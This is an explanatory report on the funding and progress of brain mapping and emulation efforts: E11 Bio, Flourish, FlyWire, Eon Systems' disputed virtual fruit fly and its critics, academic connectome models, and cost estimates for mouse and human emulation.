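E11 Bio describes itself as philanthropically funded. It was one of the first focused research organizations, which run like start-ups, with a full-time team and a fixed lifetime. Neurotech Futures' *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* (2026) puts the typical budget for such an organization at $50 million to $100 million over five to seven years. It also reports that Convergent Research, a nonprofit that has backed a dozen of them since 2021, has invested $400 million, an average of about $33 million each. If E11 Bio is near that average, it has roughly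 the budget of a mid-sized start-up to reduce a brain-mapping cost of billions of dollars.

The case for the model is that brain mapping needs steady engineering by a large team, which is hard to do in a university laboratory, and produces a public good that a company can't easily sell. The White House makes much the same argument in a 2026 report, *Science: A New Golden Age*, using mammalian brain mapping as an example. This suggests that the US government might fund such organizations itself, in which case future ones like E11 Bio would rely less on private money.

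### Flourish

Flourish has a different purpose from these nonprofits and far more money than any of them can put into a single project. Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, cites a Wired report of June 4, 2026 that the company had raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos provided about a fifth. Other backers included Alphabet's start-up fund GV, Lux Capital and the health investor Catalio. The round was larger than the total Convergent Research has put into its dozen organizations. Bezos's share alone would pay for a mouse connectome if E11 Bio's cost target were realistic.

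Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon founded Flourish in 2025. Reardon had sold a wristband company, CTRL-Labs, to Meta. They want to build AI that uses much less power than language models. By the company's figures, a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information, and Flourish hopes to cut that by more than a factor of ten. It plans a neuroscience laboratory with its own electron microscopes to study *cortical columns*, small groups of neurons that many neuroscientists believe play a key part in how the cortex processes information. It expects a breakthrough within five years. Before that, it wants to put a model that learns continuously on consumer devices, and it is reportedly in talks with a chipmaker.

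Flourish's plan doesn't require a copy of any particular brain. If Reardon is right that the cortex runs on some general principle, a few well-mapped columns might be enough to find it, and the company would have no commercial reason to map the rest of the animal. So Flourish isn't trying to reach any of the four stages of emulation. But it would end up with microscopes, tracing software and people who turn wiring into working models, all in one company. That is most of what it would need to emulate a small animal, and it could later decide to try. Its investors are also paying for an algorithm that competitors lack, which gives it a reason to keep its maps private that Janelia and the Allen Institute don't have.

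### Who paid for which map

Funding for these projects is usually mixed, as it was for FlyWire. Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images while HHMI hosted it at Janelia. The years of tracing and proofreading that followed took place mostly at Princeton, at Bock's new laboratory at the University of Vermont, and at the UK Medical Research Council's Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge. Grants from the NIH BRAIN Initiative supported all three groups, alongside other public money and funding from Wellcome. FlyWire also lists IARPA, Google and Amazon among its core funders.

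The Cambridge laboratory has been mapping connectomes for longer than any of the private ones. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* describes its part in the worm connectome of 1986, the fly larva of 2023, the female fly brain of 2024 and the male fly of 2026. Another fly connectome, published in *Nature* three months before the male one, also had federal support, according to AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026). The table shows the funders each project credits.

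| Map | Government funders | Private and charitable funders |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | UK Medical Research Council, through its own laboratory | none credited |
| Female fly brain, 2024 | NIH, National Science Foundation, IARPA, UK Medical Research Council | Wellcome, Princeton, Google, Amazon |
| Mouse cortex, one cubic millimeter, 2025 | IARPA, NIH | none credited |
| Fly nervous system, June 2026 | NIH, National Science Foundation | some, as federal money covered only part |
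| Male fly nervous system, September 2026 | UK Medical Research Council | HHMI, Wellcome, Boehringer Ingelheim Fonds, a Cambridge trust |

Janelia's 2020 map of part of the fly brain comes closest to being entirely privately funded. Most of the other maps would have been smaller or later without public grants, but the table can't show how much smaller because these projects list their funders without saying how much each gave.

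Private institutions have contributed mainly by keeping research teams together. HHMI kept a fly-mapping team going for twenty years, which few grant programs would do, and the Allen Institute already had an electron microscopy group when IARPA wanted one. A government that decided to build its own program could copy this arrangement or keep paying the same laboratories.

Bock has moved from private money to public. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation, the US agency for basic research, awarded $19 million over five years for an observatory that he will lead in Vermont. About $16 million goes to Bock and the remaining $3 million to the University of California San Diego, according to Flavin (2026), in *UVM receives $19M grant to build a national neuroscience observatory*. Bock wants to run smaller comparative projects for researchers who have no access to such microscopes, according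 to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), and the observatory will not try to map the next whole brain. The University of Vermont's *UVM Launches $19 Million National Observatory to Unlock Secrets of Neurobiology* gives as examples how learning changes a brain's wiring and how a shark's eye works. The grant will widen access to the tools but do little directly to bring an emulation closer.

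### What a private owner could withhold

No owner could take back the existing maps, because thousands of scientists use them and anyone may keep a copy. E11 Bio's *PRISM Technology* also offers its raw images, tracing results and training data under a license that lets anyone reuse them, including companies. The license requires people who publish an altered version to share it on the same terms, but a company can improve the data and keep the result in-house. Flourish can therefore learn from every map in the table without sharing anything in return.

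A few of the things these laboratories have built are already restricted. In the clearest case, the nonprofit E11 Bio supplies the DNA for its barcodes only to academic and nonprofit laboratories. A company would have to strike a deal or make its own version from the published design, which would take some months.

New data are easier to withhold. A firm that bought ten microscopes and hired experienced people could map mouse tissue for years without sharing its results. Its lead over public laboratories would probably be modest while IARPA, NIH and the National Science Foundation are paying for similar maps. Experienced staff are scarcer than microscopes, and so few people work directly on emulation that a company with Flourish's budget could hire enough of them to slow everyone else down, even if all the data stayed public.

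The most valuable secret would be a method for working out how neurons behave from how they look. The lack of one is the main reason the worm's wiring diagram has not yet led to a working emulation. Such a method might fit in a few files, and its owner could apply it at once to the public maps of the fly and, later, the mouse, without having made them. Open maps would shorten the owner's path to an emulation as much as a government's, so a government trying to catch up would lack only the method.

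## What have the start-ups and nonprofits that aim at uploading shown?

No group that openly aims at uploading has shown a method for inferring how neurons behave from how they look, or produced a validated emulation of any animal. The closest any has come to a result is a March 2026 demonstration by Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up. Eon connected a published model of a fruit fly's brain to a published model of a fly's body and announced that it had uploaded a fly. University researchers have since done more with the same kind of public data and checked their results better.

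### Four small organizations

In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), gives three reasons to emulate brains: to treat disease, to find the algorithms that evolution discovered, and to upload people. He thinks uploads could keep pace with superintelligent AI while retaining human values. Untapped Ventures, which invested in Eon, reports that the company raised $3.5 million in a seed round led by Protocol Labs, a software company. Philip Shiu, first author of the fly-brain model in the demonstration, runs Eon's engineering. Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg advise Eon, so neither is an outside judge of its claims.

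Memazing is the start-up of Sebastian Seung, who helped judge the preservation prizes and whose federal grants support FlyWire. The journalist Ashlee Vance broke the news of the company in December 2025 in *Connectome Pioneer Sebastian Seung Is Building A Digital Brain*. Core Memory's podcast episode with Seung, *The Next Step Toward Understanding The Nature Of Intelligence* (2025), describes a plan to build digital brains from maps of animal brains. The hoped-for results include AI that uses less energy and is easier to align with human values.

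The two nonprofits do more to promote emulation than to build it. Carboncopies gives university lectures, supports student groups, and is writing an ethics framework for emulation. The Foresight Institute holds workshops on emulation and offers grants for work that might make AI safer, including emulation.

### How the virtual fly works

In a video from Eon Systems, a virtual fly walks toward slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post the company published two days after Andregg's announcement, describes a four-step loop.

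1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar on the legs or mouthparts activates taste neurons, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The software reads a few output neurons that Eon's team picked by hand. Two of them, DNa01 and DNa02, control turning. Another, oDN1, sets forward speed, a small antennal group triggers grooming, and MN9, which moves the fly's feeding tube, triggers eating. A real fly has more than 1,000 *descending neurons*, which carry commands from the brain to the body.
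4. Ready-made controllers turn those commands into leg movements. They belong to NeuroMechFly, a published body model with 87 joints, and had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its senses change, and the loop starts again.

The brain model comes from a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shiu and colleagues. It treats every neuron as a *leaky integrate-and-fire* unit, which adds up its inputs, slowly forgets them, and fires when the total gets high enough. The equations are short, as Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, set them out:

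τₘ · dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

τₛ · dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting level of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it has recently received. The time constants τₘ and τₛ are 20 and 5 milliseconds, so the effect of an input fades quickly. When an excitatory neuron fires, it raises g in each neuron it contacts by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, and an inhibitory neuron lowers g by the same amount. A neuron fires when v reaches −45 millivolts, then resets. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses must act at once to fire a resting neuron.

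The model's neurons all have the same parameters and differ only in their wiring and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. Shiu's team chose the one free number, 0.275, so that sugar would activate MN9. The feeding in Eon's video therefore rests on a response that the team had tuned the model to give. Tuning doesn't explain all of the model's results, though, because they held up under a 30 percent change in that number, and experiments in real flies confirmed most of its predictions about feeding and grooming.

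### Would a script have done as well?

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay from Preserving Hope, a newsletter on brain preservation, argues that the video would look much the same if a few lines of code replaced the brain model. The code would make the fly groom when there is dust on its antennae, feed when its mouth touches sugar, and otherwise walk, turning toward the stronger taste. It would send much the same commands to the same controllers, which would produce the same steps and strokes.

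Lifelike movement is very weak evidence that a virtual fly's brain model is right, because earlier virtual flies moved realistically without using a connectome. The NeuroMechFly team published a video of its virtual fly finding its way around an environment, and Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another that walks and flies under the control of an artificial neural network trained on recordings of real flies.

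In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, coordinate the six legs. Eon's model has none of them, because the FlyWire map covers only the brain. Eon also fed the brain model the output of a separate published model of the fly's visual system, but the company describes these signals in its post as "decorative" because they barely affect behavior. According to Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the visual model supplied the glowing brain activity shown beside the walking fly in the video.

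Eon acknowledges nearly all of this in its technical post. It compares the descending neurons to a steering wheel, an accelerator and a brake, and warns against reading the results as proof that structure alone can produce the fly's full range of behavior. The company's publicity was less careful. Alex Wissner-Gross, Eon's co-founder, wrote that the video did not show "a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology" (Wright, *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*). That is true of the brain model but misleading about the legs, whose controllers had learned to imitate real flies.

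Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy". The Verge could not establish what that meant (*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, 2026), and Eon's technical post does not explain it. Eon's website discusses accuracy alongside the 2024 *Nature* paper, so the figure probably describes how often the older brain model's predictions matched experiments. If so, it does not measure the accuracy of the behavior in the video.

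### The objections and Eon's reply

Ken Hayworth, who ran the preservation prizes, called the video misleading and accused Eon of chasing money from naive investors. He wants uploading to work, so his criticism carries more weight than a general skeptic's would. His scientific objection is that nobody has catalogued how each type of neuron and synapse in the fly behaves. He expects the catalogue to take years, possibly decades, and thinks a human upload is at least many decades away.

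Alexander Bates, a Harvard neurobiologist, told The Verge that a claim this large needed a full specification and clear measures against real data, and added, "Also, the fly does not fly." Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said that Eon had captured the connections but not the neurotransmitters or the strength of the synapses. This is slightly overstated, because the model includes estimates of both. Software predicts each neuron's transmitter from its appearance, and the number of synapses stands in for their strength, but nobody measured either one in the animal.

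Andregg stood by the claim. He told The Verge that uploading is not "a binary concept" and comes in levels, and he described the fly as a minimum viable product. He also said his group thinks the fly is conscious in a limited sense, but he offered no test of that. The neuroscientist Karl Friston told Wright that inferring experience from a simulation is a category error.

Dividing emulation into levels is a reasonable idea. The 2008 roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute has a section on levels of emulation and success criteria. The 2024 brain model comes fairly close to what Zanichelli and colleagues call a minimal brain emulation, falling short mainly on the diversity of cell types.

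The reply doesn't justify the word "upload". If a connectome-based model counts as a partial upload, then Preserving Hope is right that Shiu's model was one in 2024, before Eon was publicly known. Eon's fly also doesn't reproduce any particular animal. It combines the wiring of one female fly, a body modeled on another insect, and a visual system tuned to perform a task, and it has no memories from any animal. Shiu described it more modestly, telling The Transmitter for *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model".

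### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington posted a pointed reply, *The digital sphinx* (2026). They used the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* as the brain of a virtual fruit fly. The fly walked, even though a worm has no legs and so nothing in its wiring can specify how to use six of them.

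Brunton's team left the worm network fixed and put trainable artificial networks on either side of it, one to carry the fly's sensations in and one to carry commands out to the leg muscles. They then used *deep reinforcement learning*, in which software tries many movements and strengthens those that earn a reward, in this case for matching a real fly's steps. The artificial networks learned to make the body walk, while the worm's neurons mostly supplied varied activity for them to work with.

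Reviewers at the journal *eLife* liked the warning but found gaps in the argument. Brunton's team suggested that a random network would have worked as well as the worm's, but two reviewers pointed out that nobody had tested this or tried shuffling the worm's wiring. Worms crawl in rhythmic waves, so the training may have found a useful rhythm in the worm's circuits. A reviewer also suspected that the method would fail on harder tasks, such as navigating by sight.

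The sphinx learned the links between its brain and body, whereas Eon's post says that its team set them by hand. The sphinx experiment shows that a trained interface can make almost any brain model look competent. Eon's fly has a related weakness, because its skill comes from the pre-trained controllers. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told The Transmitter that Eon had disclosed too little for anyone to know whether its model was more accurate than a random network.

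Eon had approached Brunton and Tuthill in early 2025 about working together, but no collaboration followed.

### What an untrained connectome can do

In October 2026 Minnick and colleagues, at the University of California, Santa Cruz, published the kind of test that Eon's critics had asked for. They used a newer map that joins a female fly's brain to its nerve cord and so includes the leg motor neurons that Eon lacked. The network has 172,433 units and 35.7 million synapses. Every neuron used the settings of the 2024 brain model, and the team trained no part of the network.

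The team first tested the model without a body. They stimulated 15 pathways whose role in real flies is known, and set the passing criteria beforehand. Seven pathways passed. For example, sugar activated the feeding neuron and bitter suppressed it, and neurons that detect a looming object activated the giant fiber, which triggers escape. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2 percent of its target's input. Some failures had a clear cause. The giant fiber could not activate its own motor neuron, because in the animal the two also communicate through an electrical junction that the connectome leaves out. Once the team added that junction by hand, the signal got through.

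Then they put the network in the NeuroMechFly body and had it search for odor sources behind walls. Twenty simulated flies each walked nine arenas with 32 sources in total. The team repeated the runs with a shuffled network, in which every neuron kept its number of connections but had random partners. They also repeated them with the *mushroom body* removed, a region flies use to learn about odors.

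| Controller | Average number of sources found, of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.80 |
| Measured wiring, mushroom body removed | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 |
| Program that knows where every source is, but stops at walls | 29.00 |

The team also recorded the intact network's leg commands and replayed them to a fly that started facing 30 degrees from the original direction. That fly found 2 percent of an arena's sources. From the same starting position, the network found 94 percent when it could respond to its senses. This rules out that the legs were just following a route that happened to pass the sources.

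These controls make the study much stronger than Eon's video, but the wiring does less than the table suggests. The walking pattern still comes from the body model, though the leg motor neurons set how strongly each leg moves. More importantly, a hand-written rule chooses which way to turn by comparing the odor on the left and right sides. The network contributes only one number, which sets how strongly the fly approaches or avoids the odor. When the team removed the mushroom body and fixed that number at a constant, the fly again found every source in a test arena, so a constant would steer as well as the brain does. The shuffling shows that the real wiring produces a healthy approach signal and that random wiring with the same statistics doesn't.

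The team had more trouble with learning. They weakened certain mushroom-body synapses while a simulated fly walked through an odor, as the chemical dopamine does in real flies. All 20 flies reached the odor before training, and none did afterwards. But the result was the same when the team applied the training signal with no odor present, so the flies had not learned to associate the odor with anything. The network was far too active, with about 68 percent of the neurons that encode odors responding to any given smell, against 5 to 10 percent in a real fly. When the team reduced one class of synapses to 15 percent of their strength, fewer neurons responded, and training then worked only when the odor was present. Eon had described its own fly as unable to form long-term memories, and this university group added a simple kind of memory to the same type of model.

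Most of the money was public. Minnick and colleagues list grants from the US National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation, California's stem cell agency and the University of California, as well as from Schmidt Futures, a private philanthropy. Minnick, who designed the study and ran the experiments, declared no funding of his own. Each simulation ran on two processor cores and 12 gigabytes of memory, so a modest laboratory could repeat the work.

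Publicly funded groups are ahead of the start-ups in emulating the fly. They made the maps, have a more complete model, and publish controls that let others judge it. Other academic researchers have simulated the nerve cord and found a small circuit that generates the walking rhythm, whereas Eon had to take that rhythm from a controller. But none of these models matches the recorded activity of a whole fly brain.

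### Tests for a real upload

Scientists have no consensus on what "good enough" means for an emulation, a researcher named Brown says in an article from MIT's McGovern Institute. Eon said in March that it was drafting a framework for measuring the fidelity of emulations and would ask for comments. Carboncopies is preparing a Brain Emulation Challenge on the same problem, and it held a workshop in 2025 that included Shiu. A standard written by Eon alone would have little credibility, because the company would be evaluating its own product.

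Critics have proposed several tests, mostly of what happens inside the model. Carboncopies wants an emulation's neurons to fire in the same patterns and rhythms as those of a living fly, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular. Reaching food would not count, because a program that works nothing like a brain can do that too.

Both Carboncopies and Preserving Hope ask whether a supposed upload has the patch of activity that serves as a fly's internal compass. The patch moves around a ring of neurons as the fly turns, keeping track of its heading. Researchers have already reproduced it in a model of one compass region, so a whole-brain model ought to show it too, without anyone building it in. Carboncopies also asks whether the model changes state as a fly does. A hungry fly and a full one respond differently to the same sugar, but Eon's model responds the same way every time.

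These tests could validate a generic fly brain, but an upload of one individual needs a harder test. Carboncopies' question about the memories of a particular animal suggests one. Experimenters would train some flies to avoid an odor and leave others untrained, then preserve, scan and model all of them. People who did not know which flies had been trained would run the models and see which ones avoided the odor. A script could not pass, because only the scanned tissue would show which flies had been trained. No group is close to trying this, since it requires reading the strength of synapses from images. The learning in the Santa Cruz model doesn't count, because the team imposed it on the software.

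A smaller animal might be a better place to start. Davy Deng, a doctoral student in Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that a small worm offers the most scientifically grounded route to emulation. He may be right, but the worm's brain has proved hard to emulate even though researchers have had its connectome for forty years.

### Why claim so much so early?

A start-up needs investors long before it has anything to sell. An emulation becomes commercially useful when researchers can trust experiments on it. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives the example of trying some experiments digitally before doing them in animals, which could save money in mental health research. Customers for that service would insist on validation, but seed investors are betting on the team and the idea, and a video of a walking fly makes the idea look real to them.

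Preserving Hope estimates that Eon's careful technical post would have reached a few hundred neuroscientists on its own, whereas the claim "We've uploaded a fruit fly" reached millions and drew a "wow" from Elon Musk. The economics blog Marginal Revolution said in *A Fly Has Been Uploaded* (2026) that "this is not a simulation", but also noted that the work was unpublished. Such publicity also helps with hiring, which is valuable in a field with fewer than 500 people.

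The company gets these benefits, while a false claim mostly harms others who work on emulation. Investors may neglect slower groups, and governments may misjudge how close anyone is to emulating a brain. Carboncopies compares the episode to cold fusion, a supposed source of limitless energy whose announcement at a 1989 press conference left a lasting stigma on the subject. Eon may still succeed, as other companies have after overselling early products, but outsiders should give its announcements little weight until it releases code and data.

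### Where Eon and Memazing stood in December 2026

Memazing appears to have shown nothing in public in the year after its launch. Eon's fly had not visibly changed either. When Nexithon Technologies wrote about Eon in early December, it still relied on the March demonstration. Eon does not appear to have published the promised fidelity framework or a scientific paper on the demonstration. Andregg had said in March that Eon would supply the missing nerve cord by scanning a fly's brain and body together. By September, two maps that include the nerve cord were public.

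Eon's larger goal is a full emulation of a mouse brain by about March 2028, and it may have made original progress toward it. Eon Systems' *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, a March 2026 version of its website, says that the company had imaged 1.81 cubic millimeters of mouse brain, at about one cubic millimeter a month. If that figure is right, a company with a few million dollars has imaged more mouse brain tissue than the government's MICrONS project, which would be a considerable feat of engineering.

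Eon is still far from emulating a mouse brain. The brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimeters, so at the March rate the imaging alone would take about 40 years. Finishing in two years would require microscopes about twenty times as fast from the first day. Eon says that its rate is increasing, but the rest of a connectome costs more than the imaging, and even the $100 million price that E11 Bio hopes for is almost thirty times Eon's seed round. Eon would then have to work out how 70 million neurons behave, without the recordings that fly researchers already have.

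## Could private money pay for a human emulation before a government program exists?

Private money could pay for an emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish, and possibly of a mouse. Nobody who openly aims at a human emulation has nearly enough money to build one, but no government has a program to build one either. If a private group builds one first, it will probably be an AI company, which would already own the computers and could automate much of the research.

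### What each stage would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues expect an emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Max Schons, who led their project, gives figures for larger brains in his essay for Asimov Press. The dates he gives depend on someone providing the money.

| Goal | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation of a fly or larval zebrafish | $100 million or somewhat more | three to eight years from 2026 |
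| First mouse connectome | low hundreds of millions | about five years of work |
| First mouse emulation | about $1 billion | 2030s |
| First human connectome | about $100 billion | none given |
| First human emulation | tens of billions | late 2040s |

These are one group's guesses. The Allen Institute published much the same dates in May 2026, but the neuroscientist it quotes, Anton Arkhipov, is a co-author of the survey. Schons himself writes that the mouse emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take ten years longer, and that the human one could be delayed by another 20 to 50 years.

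In the table, the first human emulation also costs less than the connectome it would need. Schons estimated the connectome's cost at today's prices, by multiplying the mouse figure by a thousand, and he presumably expects prices to fall a long way before the 2040s.

Zanichelli and colleagues also mark $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one on a chart of falling costs. These figures are budgets, though people sometimes quote them as price estimates. To map a whole brain within them, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about $14 for a mouse and a little over $1 for a human. Mapping the first worm cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent projects on small animals have cost about $100 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues project about $1 by 2030. That looks optimistic for mammals, since Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per rodent neuron.

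### Scanning a human brain

Scanning is the easiest part to calculate. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimeters, or 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels at a resolution of 10 nanometers. The fastest electron microscopes use many beams at once and record 100 to 200 million voxels a second. At the top speed, one machine would need about 80 years and 20 machines would need about four. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust similarly estimated that 20 machines would need about five years.

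A human brain is about 2,400 times as large, so imaging it would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years (80 × 2,400). If each microscope lasts four years, the project needs about 48,000 of them, which would cost $96 billion at $2 million each.

That total depends heavily on the assumed price and speed of the microscopes. They sell for $500,000 to $10 million, and *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) uses $4 million, which doubles the bill. The paper also reports that the cubic millimeter of human cortex mapped by Harvard and Google took 326 days to image. At that pace, a mouse brain would take about 450 microscope-years instead of 80, partly because the team scanned at a finer resolution. A human brain would take more than a million microscope-years, and the machines would cost about $1 trillion.

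Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper because it works with light microscopes that cost a few hundred thousand dollars. LICONN, the most developed method for mapping every neuron this way, images a thousandth of a cubic millimeter in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would cover about 1.3 cubic millimeters a year, and imaging a human brain would take some 900,000 microscope-years. But LICONN uses an ordinary microscope, and other light microscopes, priced at up to $250,000, record voxels 56 times as fast, though not yet at the resolution needed to trace neurons. If engineers could reach that resolution at that speed, imaging a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years.

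A one-year scan would then need 16,000 microscopes, for about $4 billion. Spreading the scan over four years, the service life assumed in the electron microscope estimate, would cut that to 4,000 microscopes and $1 billion. Over the same four years, the expansion route is nearly a hundred times cheaper than electron microscopy, because it needs a twelfth of the microscope-years and each machine costs an eighth as much.

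Nobody has built this combined instrument, so its speed is a projection. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* also includes a calculation for a $250,000 microscope that images only a third of a cubic millimeter a year. Imaging a mouse brain with $100 million worth of these microscopes would take 3.75 years, and a human brain would take about 9,000. The combined instrument would have to be more than 200 times as fast. Each extra round of staining would add to the imaging time, and E11 Bio's barcodes took seven rounds.

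Besides paying for microscopes, a project would have to pay technicians to cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimeter each and put every block through four or five days of chemistry. At 1.5 hours of handling per block, this would occupy about 900 people for a year. The images would fill about 10 exabytes even after hundredfold compression. Storing them for a year would cost $2.4 billion at ordinary cloud prices, though a project could build its own storage for less.

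### Why the totals are so far apart

Most of the disagreement is about human labor. Wellcome estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take up to 17 years and that proofreading it would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 for each of its 70 million neurons. At the same rate, proofreading a human brain would cost $9 trillion to $26 trillion.

In 2025, Google released PATHFINDER, a tracing tool that cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, according to Schons. Its neural network, trained on thousands of human-checked neurons, checks whether each proposed join between fragments would look like a real neuron and rejects implausible ones. This would reduce the cost of proofreading a mouse connectome to between $90 million and $260 million, close to Schons's total for a first mouse connectome. Proofreading a human connectome would still cost $110 billion to $320 billion, so anyone who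 expects a human connectome for $100 billion or less is assuming that proofreading will be almost fully automated.

The estimates also cover different imaging costs. Twenty microscopes at $2 million each cost $40 million, a small part of the $200 million to $300 million that Wellcome allowed for imaging, which presumably also covers staff, tissue preparation and storage. Scaling that whole budget by brain volume gives $480 billion to $720 billion for a human, compared with the $96 billion above for microscopes alone.

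A human scan would therefore cost between about $1 billion, with a microscope that does not exist, and hundreds of billions, with existing methods. Whether a private group could afford it depends almost entirely on whether someone builds that microscope and automates the proofreading.

### What private groups have

The table compares these costs with real budgets. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) covers companies that make brain implants, the part of neurotechnology that investors like best. None of the groups listed is trying to fund a human connectome.

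| Source of money | Amount | Share of a $1 billion mouse emulation | Share of a $100 billion human connectome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eon Systems, seed round | $3.5 million | 0.35% | 0.0035% |
| Convergent Research, a dozen organizations since 2021 | $400 million | 40% | 0.4% |
| Flourish, 2026 round | $500 million | 50% | 0.5% |
| 31 brain-implant companies since 2011 | $4.32 billion | 432% | 4.3% |

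To emulate a mouse, Eon would have to raise hundreds of times as much money as it has so far. Flourish could pay for much of a mouse emulation, but it wants an algorithm instead. The implant companies show that investors will put billions into neurotechnology when it promises medical products within a few years. Neuralink has raised $1.24 billion, and Science Corporation, whose products include a retinal implant, raised $630 million in 2026 alone.

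Donors have more money than start-ups. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute has an endowment of more than $20 billion and has already shown that it is willing to spend decades mapping brains. A few individuals have fortunes above $100 billion, although mostly in shares they could not sell quickly. The institute or one of these individuals could pay for a human scan if the cost fell to a few billion dollars, but no donor has said that they intend to.

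The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary, with additional money from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai, are instead paying for Stanford's digital brain, which The Transmitter reported on in November 2026. The university would not disclose the sum. Scientists will collect about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people, or some 140 hours each, as the volunteers watch scenes, pay attention, remember and talk. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes the aim as a predictive model that will help research and guide treatment. Because the scanners work from outside the skull and cannot distinguish single neurons, even a complete success would contribute very little to an emulation.

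### What money buys slowly

A funder with $100 billion could pay for a brain scan and still not have an emulation. The hardest remaining problem is probably working out the rules by which synapses change. They strengthen or weaken within seconds, over hours as memories form, and over weeks as neurons grow new connections. A model with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for a few minutes, but it couldn't learn someone's name.

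These rules are hard to measure because the microscopes that show a synapse in enough detail also destroy it. Researchers would have to grow neurons of a known type in a dish for one to three months, stimulate them, fix them with chemicals and read out their molecules. Each measurement captures one moment in one neuron and would cost perhaps $30 to $100. Nobody knows whether the program would need closer to a million measurements or a hundred million. A million would cost around $100 million, while a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than the optimistic estimate for the scan.

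Scientists could simulate the molecules instead, but this is slow. One recent simulation of a single signaling pathway in a dendritic spine, the tiny bulge that carries a synapse, took about ten days on a supercomputer node to cover ten seconds of activity. Learning takes minutes to hours and uses many pathways.

Small errors in the rules that an emulation's synapses follow could matter a great deal. Benzodiazepines impair memory and antidepressants change how people process emotion, both without first rewiring the brain. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person on a drug that never wears off. A buyer who wanted the person, or a trustworthy copy of them, would not accept such an emulation.

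Testing takes time too. If a team scans a human brain and then finds that it missed an important molecule, it can't rescan the brain, because the tissue is gone. A careful team would first emulate at least one mouse, and more likely several, and would have to run each emulation for months to learn whether its memories drift as a mouse's do. Schons thinks even the mouse should wait for success with a fly or a fish. The recordings alone are slow to make. The zebrafish dataset that pairs activity with structure has taken several years and more than $10 million since 2019.

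Preservation clients have the strongest personal motive to pay for an emulation, but the first emulations might be no use to them. Schons expects these to be generic because modelers will have to combine data from many individuals.

### What governments are doing

The United States has the largest public program for mapping mammalian brains. The NIH launched BRAIN CONNECTS in 2023 with eleven grants, some for electron microscope pipelines to map the mouse brain, according to *NIH BRAIN Initiative launches projects* from NINDS, the NIH institute for neurological disease. Schons reports that the program aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. The NIH BRAIN Initiative also aims to produce a wiring diagram of the human brain, but at a lower resolution that would probably be too coarse for an emulation.

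The NIH BRAIN Initiative has had an unstable budget. Its *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* gives $680 million for fiscal year 2023, $402 million for 2024 and $321 million for 2025, a drop of more than half in two years. Congress provided $429 million for 2026, according to the Society for Neuroscience (2026), but $195 million of that came from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law whose funding ended in 2026. Unless Congress made up the difference, the 2027 budget would fall to about $234 million, a third of its 2023 level. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organizations asked for $468 million to prevent this.

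Grants are small as well. In August 2026 the NIH announced a program on brain circuits that offers around $1 million a year to teams of three to six investigators, and gave them 38 days to apply. A former grant recipient told The Transmitter that "a month is crazy" (*Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative*, 2026). A thousand such grants would provide in one year about what Schons thinks a mouse emulation would cost.

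Europe once came closer to making human emulation a public goal. The neuroscientist Henry Markram promoted the Human Brain Project as a way to simulate a whole human brain within about a decade, and the European Union chose it as a flagship research project in 2013. Hundreds of neuroscientists objected in an open letter the next year, partly because they thought the goal was premature. New managers turned the project toward shared data, software and computing. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million, without having simulated a human brain. Governments therefore have a reason to be wary of setting that goal again.

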